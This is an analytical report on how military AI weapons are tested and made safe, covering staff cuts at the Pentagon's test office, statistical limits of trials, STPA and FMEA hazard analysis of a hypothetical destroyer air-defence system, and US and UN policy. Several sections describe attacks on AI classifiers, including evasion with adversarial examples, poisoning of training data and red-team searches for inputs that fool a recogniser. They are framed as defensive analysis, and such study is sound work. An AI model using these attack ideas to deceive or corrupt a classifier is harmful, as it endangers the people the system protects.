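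Its results for weapons of all kinds were mixed.

| DOT&E's judgement | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable (for example, reliable and safe enough) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The yearly numbers are too small to show a trend. If each system had a 53% chance of proving effective, four or fewer out of 11 would prove effective about one time in five by luck. The gaps in the testing are more informative. DOT&E did not have enough data for a full assessment in ten of its 28 system reports. It rated the testing as only partly adequate or inadequate in ten of 26 evaluations. One reason was that the tested system did not represent the one that forces received, and another was that cyber testers were not allowed to test some networks.

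DOT&E now has far fewer people to do this work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff to 30, saying a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons (Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*). The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Published figures for the size of the cut differ. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), but the breakdown by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89. The breakdown may leave out units that the reorganisation abolished. Only 82 civilians worked there at the time, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*.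 The number of authorised posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026, the date of GAO's latest figure.

The list of programmes that DOT&E oversees also shrank, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so not all of this was lost oversight. Even with the shorter list, there are now nearly four programmes for every civilian post, up from two or three before the staff cut, depending on which earlier staffing figure is right.

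Staff told GAO that they were overseeing more programmes, often outside their fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That is a serious gap, given how much jamming disrupts drones in Ukraine. DOT&E has almost rebuilt its cyber unit, which had ten posts before the cut and nine in January. But the reorganisation abolished the directorate whose work included emerging technologies.

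As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on the Pentagon's fast route for prototyping and fielding systems, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight. Its staff warned that the services could use the fast route to avoid tests that the law requires for major programmes.

GAO accepts that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but concludes that it made troops more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO did not identify a weapon in which this had happened, but that is weak reassurance because a smaller test office would also find fewer shortfalls. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) called the cuts "costly and reckless" and complained that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify them.

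### What a clean trial can show

Even a well-staffed test office can't prove that a weapon never fails. Suppose the weapon fails in a share p of uses, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, testers usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p. For a small p, the expression is close to e^(−pn), which equals 5% when pn is about 3. So if n trials produce no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that

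p < 3/n

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. This means that if the true rate were 1% or more, 300 trials would all succeed no more than about 5% of the time. One failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often forces use the weapon. Over 1,000 uses, that would mean about ten failures. To show a rate below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The low estimate for Patriot is one shootdown in 1.2 million sightings, and to rule out a rate that low, testers would have needed about 3.6 million trials without a failure.

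Repeated trials in the same conditions provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose a team flies a drone 300 times over ten days, and only the weather decides whether it fails. The team has then sampled only ten weather conditions, and even if the drone never fails, a failure rate as high as 26% remains plausible. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30% because it is less accurate for small numbers.) Testers can get more evidence by spreading the flights over more days and places, though this costs more than repeating them on the same afternoon.

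### An enemy who chooses the conditions

The 3/n rule bounds the average failure rate under conditions like those in the trial, but not the rate in the worst condition, which an enemy looks for.

Suppose a target recogniser always fails against one vehicle marking, which appears by chance in one image out of 10,000. A trial with 300 random images has a 97% chance of missing the flaw. If the enemy discovers the marking and paints it on every vehicle, the recogniser fails every time. The trial correctly estimated the average failure rate on random images, but the enemy has changed which images the recogniser receives. The default passwords in GAO's review pose the same problem, because a weapon with one can pass every firing trial.

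Adding attacks to the trial helps, but counting failed attacks does not produce a reliable 3/n limit. A real enemy learns from each failure, so its attempts are neither independent nor similar to the testers'. It may also have more time. If a red team finds no weakness in 41 hours, and weaknesses turn up at a steady average rate, that rate could still be about one every 14 hours. An enemy who worked for 1,000 hours at that rate could expect to find more than 70, and it needs only one. In practice the rate would probably fall as the enemy used up the easy ones.

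US Navy lieutenant Sean Courtney explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that the Pentagon's manual for testing AI requires checks on unfamiliar inputs but does not make deliberate attack a formal stage of testing. A system could therefore pass its operational tests and still be easy to deceive. Congress has ordered a separate security framework for AI. Courtney recommends requiring testers to attack every model before it moves on to later tests, and to put the results in the same record as its ordinary performance.

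### A model that changes after the test

The rule also stops applying when the model is updated, because the n trials tested the old version, and n is zero for the new one until someone tests it. Retraining can improve a model on average and still make it fail on images it used to recognise.

For a recogniser that only labels images, testers can recover much of the evidence without repeating the original 300 trials, by running the new version on recordings from them. If it makes no mistakes, the 1% limit applies to it too, provided that its developers did not use those recordings to train it or to choose between versions. If they did, the result may show only that the model has learned the test. The Pentagon's manual addresses part of this problem by requiring government test data that are independent of the contractor's training data.

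Replay works less well for a drone boat or a planning agent, whose decisions change what happens next. If the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the recording no longer shows what its sensors would have detected. The testers then need a trustworthy simulation or new trials.

Testers may not have time for either. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth called for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release. The memo also set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. Courtney says security authorisation for a military network routinely takes three to six months. Even without that authorisation, testers would need to run ten independent trials a day to support a 1% limit within 30 days, and 100 a day to support a limit of one in 1,000. A developer might release another model before they finished.

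Delaying an update until the tests are complete is also risky, because the old version may have a known weakness that the update repairs, as with the patches that took months to test. Testers can shorten the delay by keeping a large set of secret recordings ready and concentrating new trials on whatever the update changed. However, retraining a learned model can alter its behaviour on inputs very different from the examples that prompted the retraining, so testers can't be sure which behaviour to test.

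## Methods for anticipating failures during design

Testers can't try everything, so someone has to decide which failures to look for. Designers can start before there is anything to test, by analysing the plans for ways the system could cause harm.

Suppose a navy is planning a new air-defence system for its destroyers. A tracker turns radar detections into numbered tracks, an IFF unit sends each one an identification query, a learned classifier labels it, and fire-control software chooses which tracks to engage. In recommend mode, the software proposes each launch and an officer approves or refuses it. In automatic mode, the software launches interceptors by itself unless the officer orders it to hold fire.

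### Failure modes and effects analysis

The older kind of hazard analysis starts with a system's parts. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes four steps in one such method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Analysts set the scope, list the ways each part could fail, and work out the causes of each failure and its effect on the whole system. Then they score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and combine the scores into a risk priority number, usually by multiplying them. The scores below are invented, on a scale of 1 to 10.

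| Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The IFF receiver stops working without a warning | Friendly aircraft seem not to answer | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 |
| The radar loses sensitivity | Missiles appear late | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| One launcher cell jams | The ship has one interceptor fewer | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |

The silent receiver ranks first, so engineers might add a self-test that feeds it a known reply every minute. If the test lowers the difficulty-of-detection rating to 2, the number falls from 240 to 60.

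The ranking can mislead, because a rare disaster that is easy to detect might score 10 × 1 × 2 = 20, the same as the jammed launcher cell. A sensible team therefore reviews every high-severity failure, whatever its total score. FMEA also gives little help with the classifier. Analysts can write "labels a friendly jet a missile" in the first column, but the table doesn't prompt them to ask when that would happen or how the rest of the system would respond.

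### STPA: losses, hazards and the control structure

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts with a harm and works back to the commands that could cause it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps.

The first step is to list the losses, meaning anything of value that the people involved are not willing to lose, and then the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The destroyer's list might include these:

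- The system engages an aircraft that is not a valid target, which could kill civilians or friendly forces.
- A missile gets close to the ship and nothing engages it, which could sink the ship.
- The ship uses up its interceptors on minor threats, which leaves it defenceless against the next attack.

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing at most seven to ten hazards. None should mention a particular part, because that would focus attention on one cause too early. Analysts then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the system must not engage an aircraft that is not a valid target". This constraint conflicts with the one against missing an incoming missile whenever a track's identity is uncertain, so the team must decide at this stage how to weigh a wrongful engagement against a missed missile.

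The losses and hazards analysts choose also limit what they can find later. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the US Missile Defense Agency used STPA. Its worked example covers only accidental launches, so a missing command to enable firing counts as harmless, although it could be fatal for the destroyer.

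In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram that shows who or what controls what. The table describes the destroyer's control structure in words.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Sends the captain rules of engagement, IFF codes and air routes | Reports from the ship |
| Captain | Tells the officer which mode to use and which area to defend | The officer's spoken reports |
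| Officer at the console | Approves launches, orders the software to hold fire, changes the mode | Tracks and labels on a display |
| Fire-control software | Orders the launcher to launch, and interceptors to abort | Launcher status and radar tracks |
| Maintenance team | Updates the classifier | Recordings and fault reports |

Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, which may be wrong. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a controller who believes an aircraft is descending when it is climbing. The crew of the Vincennes made this mistake.

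Drawing the diagram can be useful in itself. *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, by flight testers McCafferty and Bumgardner, describes using STPA on a small remotely piloted aircraft. The team found that many members' assumptions about the aircraft were wrong. The testers, for example, had mistaken a network switch for a controller.

### STPA: harmful commands and their causes

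In the third step, analysts ask when it would be harmful to give each command, withhold it, mistime it, stop it too soon, or continue it too long.

| Command | Harmful when given | Harmful when withheld | Harmful when mistimed | Harmful when it lasts too long or ends too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | The track is a friendly jet | The track is a missile | The interceptor leaves too late to hit the missile | Does not apply to a single command |
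| Hold fire | A missile is approaching | The software is about to engage an airliner | The order arrives after the launch | It stays in force after the jet has left, or ends while the jet is still near |
| Switch to automatic | Friendly aircraft are returning to the ship | Missiles arrive faster than the officer can approve launches | The switch comes after the first missiles have got through | Automatic mode stays on after the attack |

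The fourth step is to explain how each harmful command could come about. A command to launch against a friendly jet, for example, could have several causes. The software's definition of a missile may be too broad, as Patriot's was. The jet's transponder may have failed, or the ship may have the wrong codes. The display may label the jet a "missile" without showing the officer that the label is based only on the jet's speed and a missing IFF reply. Or, when the officer orders the system to hold fire, the software may apply the order only to engagements it has not yet begun.

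An attacker can cause several of these problems deliberately. If the enemy jams the jet's reply, the ship receives nothing, just as it would if the transponder were broken. The enemy can also poison the training data so that the classifier learns to label some friendly jets as missiles. Leveson and Thomas use the same steps for security as for safety, so the analyst can add the enemy's actions to the list of possible causes.

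### When every part works

Suppose the tracker drops a track after five seconds without radar contact and gives the object a new number when it reappears. The software attaches each hold-fire order to a track number. An officer sees that the classifier has labelled a returning jet, track 41, as a missile, and orders the system to hold fire on that track. The jet turns, fades from the radar for six seconds and reappears as track 52. The software is in automatic mode and has no hold-fire order for track 52, so it fires on the jet.

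The officer had caught the classifier's mistake, and the tracker and fire-control software both met their specifications. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) might cover a tracker that assigns the wrong number, but this one assigned numbers correctly. Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can find the problem by asking how an order to hold fire could end too soon. They might then have the system transfer the order to any new track that appears where the old one should be, but this would also protect a missile that appeared there.

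Pereira and colleagues found two causes of this kind in a fictional interceptor system. Its software should enable firing only if an operator gives permission and the system has at least one active track. But operators could switch off every rule for declaring a track inactive, so a track could stay active when there was nothing to shoot at, and a mistaken permission could then enable firing. The system also switched between simulated interceptors for tests and live ones for combat. A test command sent just after a switch could reach a live launcher before the software registered the change. No part had failed in either case. Because the system was fictional, the example shows how the method works but not how often it succeeds.

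Leveson and Thomas describe a similar real incident. On a planned test, a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, and the designers had intended the software to switch to a missile in a better position, so it fired a live one instead.

Slides published by INCOSE, the professional society for systems engineers, describe such systems as unsafe but not unreliable. The slides recommend STPA for these systems and FMEA for the reverse case, where a part is unreliable but its failure harms nobody. The destroyer's designers need both methods. McCafferty and Bumgardner found it hard to identify specific hardware and software failures with STPA, and left those to an earlier component analysis.

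### Threat models and red teams

Listing "the enemy" as a cause of failure is too vague to design against, so the designers also need a threat model. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI provides a common vocabulary for this. It sorts attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge of the model. A first draft of the threat model for the destroyer might look like this.

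| Attacker's aim | What the attacker can reach | Type of attack | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a missile through | The missile's own shape and radar echo | Evasion, NIST's term for the use of adversarial examples | No launch |
| Get a missile through | Recordings that the navy will use for training | Poisoning | No launch |
| Make the ship shoot down a friendly jet | The radio signals between the jet and the ship | Jamming | A wrongful launch |
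| Use up the interceptors | The sky around the ship | A crowd of cheap drones | Too many launches |

The first two attacks fit NIST's taxonomy, but the last two don't because they require no knowledge of machine learning. A team that started from the taxonomy alone could miss the last two, which experience in war suggests are more likely.

MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It includes case studies and arranges attacks by the attacker's immediate purpose, from reconnaissance, through gaining access, to doing the final damage. The destroyer's designers could go through these stages and ask where they would notice or stop an attacker. They might find, for example, that a contractor has published the classifier's design, or that too many people can alter the training recordings. ATLAS can only include attacks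 that somebody has already tried or proposed, so it is more useful for checking a design against known attacks than for predicting new ones.

A red team can start before the system exists. The designers give it the control structure and an aim, such as making the ship fire on a friendly jet, and ask for the easiest way to achieve it. Once there is a prototype classifier, the team can also search automatically for flight paths that make a jet look like a missile. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment that supports this approach. Uesato and colleagues trained a learning system with disturbances chosen to make it fail, and discovered failures that random disturbances would have been extremely unlikely to produce.

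A red team working during design uses a simulation that may leave out the weaknesses of the finished ship. But its findings are easy to act on, because changing how the software handles track numbers might take an afternoon when the change is only in the design documents.

### Assurance cases and working standards

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the destroyer, the main claim might be that ten minutes of automatic mode in a certain patrol area poses an acceptably low risk to friendly and civilian aircraft. The team could support it with three further claims:

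- It has identified the main ways a wrongful launch could happen. The evidence is the STPA worksheets and the red team's reports.
- Each of them has a control that works. The evidence includes trials in which an order to hold fire stays with a jet after its track number changes.
- The ship meets the conditions that the trials assumed. The evidence includes a check that the IFF codes are current.

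The third claim is easy to forget. An argument based on trials with every code loaded would not have applied to the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, because that battery did not have every code loaded.

People who write an assurance case usually want to reach a favourable conclusion. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because those who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe. McCafferty and Bumgardner think STPA helps here, because starting with the losses makes it harder to use the analysis to justify an existing plan. Another precaution is to pay an independent team to look for flaws in the argument.

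The main American standard for this work is MIL-STD-882. It requires a programme to rate each hazard's probability and its severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A matrix then combines the two ratings into a risk level. The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. Shooting down an airliner is catastrophic, so the matrix rates it as at least a medium risk even if the team considers it improbable. The standard also ranks remedies, with removing the hazard through design first and warnings, procedures and training last.

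Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people don't fail at random like worn parts, so a failure rate means little for them. They note that predicted rates can be wrong even for hardware. One manufacturer predicted that an aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The thesis *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021) proposes feeding STPA's results into the Pentagon's risk matrix with a measure of how effective the remedies are.

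MIL-STD-882 avoids part of this difficulty by basing the amount of checking on how much control the software has. The destroyer's software would need the strictest checks, including code analysis, in automatic mode, but might qualify for lighter ones in recommend mode because a person makes the decision. Lighter checks seem too lenient when the officer has a minute to decide and the software is the main source of information. Code analysis also reveals little about a learned classifier, because its behaviour depends on numbers set in training.

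According to Hall's *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017), the American joint review of weapon safety begins at the earliest stage of acquisition, and its first round should be complete before full engineering development. JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, requires teams to manage risks throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for the use of AI in their organisations. Neither document sets an acceptable error rate for the destroyer's system, so the team still has to argue for one.

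### Design measures and their costs

The analysis is useful only if it changes the design. Designers can start by adding independent sensors, but they also need a rule for combining the sensors' reports. Lecture slides from MIT (2009) give an example with three altimeters. One altimeter's report is enough to send a signal that makes the system safer, but all three must agree to send one that makes it less safe. Under this rule, any one of three sensors on the destroyer could veto an automatic launch. If each sensor mistakes a friendly jet for a missile 5% of the time, independently of the others, all three make that mistake together only once in 8,000 cases. But if each recognises a real missile 90% of the time, all three agree on only 73% of missiles, so the system holds fire on the other 27%. The altimeter rule assumes that one choice is always safer, which is not true for a ship under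 attack.

Limiting the area and time in which a weapon can operate reduces the number of friendly or civilian objects it can encounter. If 12 friendly or civilian aircraft an hour pass within range, leaving automatic mode on all day exposes 288 of them to a possible mistake, while leaving it on for ten minutes exposes two. However, the defence is then slower against a missile that arrives after those ten minutes or from outside the permitted area.

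In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), former deputy defense secretary Robert Work describes LOCAAS, a small munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger search areas or longer missions.

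LOCAAS also rejected any object that didn't match its library of approved targets. The destroyer's system could similarly refer any track unlike its training data to the officer. But a new type of enemy missile would also be unfamiliar, and referring it to the officer would slow the response. The designers shouldn't rely on the classifier's own confidence to identify unfamiliar tracks, since the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues studied often gave wrong answers with high confidence when attacked.

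Protecting the training data means controlling who can change it and checking that the labels are right. If two people each check 50,000 recordings at two minutes per recording, the work takes about 3,300 hours in total, or roughly two working years for one person. The team would have to repeat some of this work for every update.

The ability to abort lets people correct a mistake after launch, if there is time. A data link would have let operators call off a LOCAAS attack, but Work says it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. He also describes a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators. The destroyer's interceptors could carry an abort link, but it would need strong authentication because an enemy who forged the signal could stop them from hitting its missile.

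### Safe defaults and how an enemy can use them

A safe default, the state a system enters when it loses a sensor or can't interpret its inputs, can do harm in conditions its designers didn't expect. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that tried to stop thieves from towing its cars by having them disable themselves if they moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the boat's movement disabled them, and the ferries came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived. In Moscow in 2012, an airliner's software blocked the thrust reversers after a soft landing because its sensors had not registered the ground. The pilots increased engine power, expecting the reversers to slow the aircraft, but it sped up and hit an embankment.

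The destroyer has no state that is safe in all conditions, since holding fire is dangerous during a missile attack and firing is dangerous at most other times. An enemy can exploit either default. If the system holds fire whenever its sensors disagree, the enemy can jam one of them just before launching a missile. If it fires when a target's identity is uncertain, the enemy can make a friendly jet hard to identify so that the destroyer fires on it.

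Designers can treat the switch to the default as one more command and ask when it would be harmful. The destroyer's system could reasonably fall back to recommend mode with a loud alarm, so that jamming slows the defence but doesn't disable it. A short-range gun with a narrow rule, such as firing only at objects too fast and low to be aircraft on approach, could stay in automatic mode as a last defence. The fallback requires an officer who is ready to take over within seconds, and the crew would need to practise the switch often. The red team should also try to trigger the default, and the designers should record how much effort that takes.

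### How many faults these methods find

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes of accidents that older methods found, plus many that they missed, at much lower cost. However, they are promoting their own method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for the evidence.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students in three groups. Each group applied a different method to each of three control systems, for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance, and wrote safety requirements for the software. The methods were FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it.

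| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The first column adds up to 100%, which suggests that it measures only the relative length of each method's list. Three identical lists would have scored 33% each, even if they included every real danger. The second column is more informative, and it contradicts the handbook, because the students using STPA missed about 30% of the types of requirement that students found with the other methods. STPA was also the slowest method, taking 23% longer than FMEA, but it produced a list 36% longer. Experienced analysts might get different results, since these students had little background in safety.

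Nobody in the experiment checked whether the requirements would have prevented real faults. A pilot study at Google came closer to doing so. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. The study concluded that doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but hindsight may have helped, and the excerpt doesn't state how many incidents the analysis would have missed.

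McCafferty and Bumgardner examined 33 commands and found 73 ways those commands could cause harm. They think STPA probably reveals more risks than the usual analysis for flight tests, but it took them much longer. The aircraft's design was already fixed, so most of their remedies were checklists, training and procedures, which MIL-STD-882 ranks last.

Learned models may need a more detailed analysis. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with an extended version that also covers the model's development and internal functions. The extended version revealed hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but it was more complex and slower. For the destroyer, an analysis that left out the classifier's development could miss a mistake in how the team collected the training data.

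*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests a better test would compare the causes that analysts predicted with the problems that occur over a system's lifetime. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a military AI system. Navies could make one by keeping their original worksheets and checking them after every incident.

### Failures that nobody has listed

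One objection to all these methods is that nobody can list an unknown failure. Perrow argued that the operators of complex systems can't foresee every interaction, and the same is probably true of designers. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA can reveal "unknown unknowns" early in development. Pereira and colleagues add that analysts know they have finished when they have examined every command. But they can examine only the commands in their diagram, so they miss the dangers of any connection they left out.

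Shortcuts that keep the analysis manageable leave further gaps. McCafferty and Bumgardner excluded harmful commands that depended on several failures at once, but the Tornado was lost through a combination of failures.

Designers can limit the consequences of a failure without knowing its cause. For example, they could fit a destroyer's launcher with a counter that allows two automatic launches and then requires an officer to turn a key. A coding error, a poisoned classifier or an unforeseen fault could then cause at most two wrongful launches before a person stepped in. The counter must be separate from the fire-control software, because otherwise the same fault could disable both.

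Where a weapon operates can also limit the harm. CNAS describes CAPTOR, an American Cold War mine that waited in deep water and released a torpedo when it heard a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were, so there was very little it could hit by mistake. A safety engineer makes a related argument about nuclear weapons in the Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war*. Command systems have produced a few false alarms in 50 years, but none led to a loss, which the engineer attributes mainly to very conservative designs. With so few alarms, luck may also have played a part.

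Limits of this kind have drawbacks. Two launches are too few against six missiles, and even one can destroy an airliner or start a wider conflict. Such limits are also harder to apply to decision-support software, which has no launcher to lock. A headquarters could cap how many proposed targets its staff approve in an hour, to give them time to check each one. But armed forces buy such software largely to get through targets faster, and a cap would slow them down.

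## Whether failures can be left until after fielding

If a designer leaves a fault for a later developer to fix, forces may have to use the weapon with the fault until somebody finds and repairs it. The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is meant to prevent this by requiring designers to make weapons robust from the start. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 instead calls for forces to field AI quickly and correct it in use.

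### What the directive demands of designers

The Department of Defense requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It must also complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Designers must protect it against tampering and hacking in proportion to the harm an intruder or an unintended engagement could do.

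The word "adaptive" makes this a demanding standard, because a weapon that resists this year's jammers may not resist next year's. But nobody can test a weapon against a countermeasure that doesn't exist yet, and the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for designers to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which, according to its glossary, does not mean never engaging a target.

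Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Outside the largest programmes, formal development starts after the preliminary design review, by which point engineers have usually chosen the main components and decided how to connect them. The officials may therefore first examine a weapon when its architecture is already expensive to change.

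The directive also provides for repairs after fielding. The weapon's owners have to monitor it for changes in its surroundings, data and use, and test any modification. Before fielding, they must show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, so designers have to build in that ability.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if it differs "substantially" from the approved one in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures. That works for a weapon that changes every few years. If a developer retrains the target recogniser every week, fifty small updates could add up to a very different weapon without any one of them requiring a review.

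The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need. The directive also applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover Maven, which helped staff prepare targets before the Minab strike. The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 covers such software, but as guidance for the staff who use it. The doctrine is unpublished, and the parts Bloomberg has reported set no standards for the software's designers.

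### Legal review and the UN talks

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a country that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the directive requires legal reviews before formal development, before fielding and when a service modifies a weapon.

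A legal review is a weak safeguard against compromise. Under the Red Cross commentary on Article 36, the review covers a weapon's normal, expected use, and a country need not foresee every misuse. A recogniser that lawyers approved because it identifies tanks reliably could still fail whenever an enemy paints a certain pattern on an ambulance. Lawyers can consider that risk only if engineers tell them about it.

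In 2019, the countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that countries that develop or buy such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and false data. Another is that risk assessment should be part of the whole cycle of design, development, testing and deployment. The principles aren't legally binding, and they don't specify which risks a designer has to remove before deployment.

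More recent negotiations have weakened a draft agreement on AI weapons. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* summarises a Washington Post report, based on three people familiar with the talks and documents, that American and Russian diplomats removed two requirements in September 2026. One was that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and the other was that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. The "predictable" requirement would have mattered most to designers, because it would have required them to show beforehand how a weapon behaves.

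In November, the convention's members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries proposed immediate negotiations on rules but failed to get them. The summary of a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), puts around 100 countries in favour of the move, with the United States, Russia and Israel against binding measures. The Red Cross's larger figure of 163 states refers to an October vote in a UN General Assembly committee. The convention has fewer members than the General Assembly and decides by consensus, so a few governments can block what most want. These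 talks are therefore unlikely to create new duties for designers before 2028.

### The missing revision of the directive

The White House's June memorandum set a deadline of September 3, 2026, for updating Directive 3000.09, but no revised text seems to be public three months after that date. In December, Vincent reported on the Pentagon's timetable for its new Autonomous Warfare Command without mentioning a revised directive, which is only weak evidence that none exists. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex by the same deadline, so some of the new rules may never become public.

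The changes the revision would make are also unknown. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it only as an updated directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The memorandum calls for annual reviews and for AI that respects the chain of command, and it requires the update to fit the administration's wider policy. That policy includes eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also making AI reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance even outside the intended operating conditions, which is a high standard if officials enforce it. An update could weaken the 2023 duties, strengthen them or leave most of them unchanged, and still fit the memorandum.

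Gallego raised concerns about the first possibility, asking the Pentagon how it would reduce the risk if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

The 2023 duties apply until a new text appears, but officials may be able to waive some of them. The January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law, and the directive is department policy. However, the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive its senior reviews, and the strategy does not specify which rule takes priority. The board could not waive duties enacted by Congress. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons last summer, according to Arms Control Today, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

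### The case for fielding first

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, treats military AI as a race in its January strategy and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants forces to give operators AI, collect feedback within days and send out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". It also wants the newest commercial models, because older ones leave troops with worse tools than the public has. The department lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers".

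The strategy doesn't define alignment, which AI researchers usually take to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. By that definition, the Pentagon is accepting some goal failures in order to move faster. The strategy gives no estimate of either risk, so a reader can't check the comparison. It also doesn't distinguish between a chatbot that formats documents and a weapon that picks targets.

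The argument is easier to assess for drone defences. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints a Pentagon release about an order to speed up their approval. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and they may give temporary or conditional approval if tests support a low or manageable risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. (Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, so some terms may have changed.)

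This is a reasonable response, because enemy drones can attack a base while its defences await approval. The order still relies on testing, and officials can review a temporary approval when it expires. But an official who refuses a request has to write down the reasons, and the release describes no such duty for an official who approves one, which makes approval the easier choice for a busy official.

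Zhang and colleagues at RAND provide a technical argument for repair after fielding. They compare attacks on AI with the contest over radar in the Second World War, and argue that a defender who detects an attack can often patch the system quickly.

History partly supports leaving failures to be fixed after fielding. In July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped clouds of metal-coated paper strips that filled German radar screens with false echoes. The British lost only 12 of 791 aircraft on the first night. The Germans realised within minutes that something was wrong and soon changed their fighter tactics, but they took until early 1944 to equip many night fighters with a longer-wavelength radar that the existing strips hardly affected. The British learned how to jam that radar after a German crew landed one of the fighters in England by mistake in July 1944. Both sides lost many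 aircrews while they waited for a fix.

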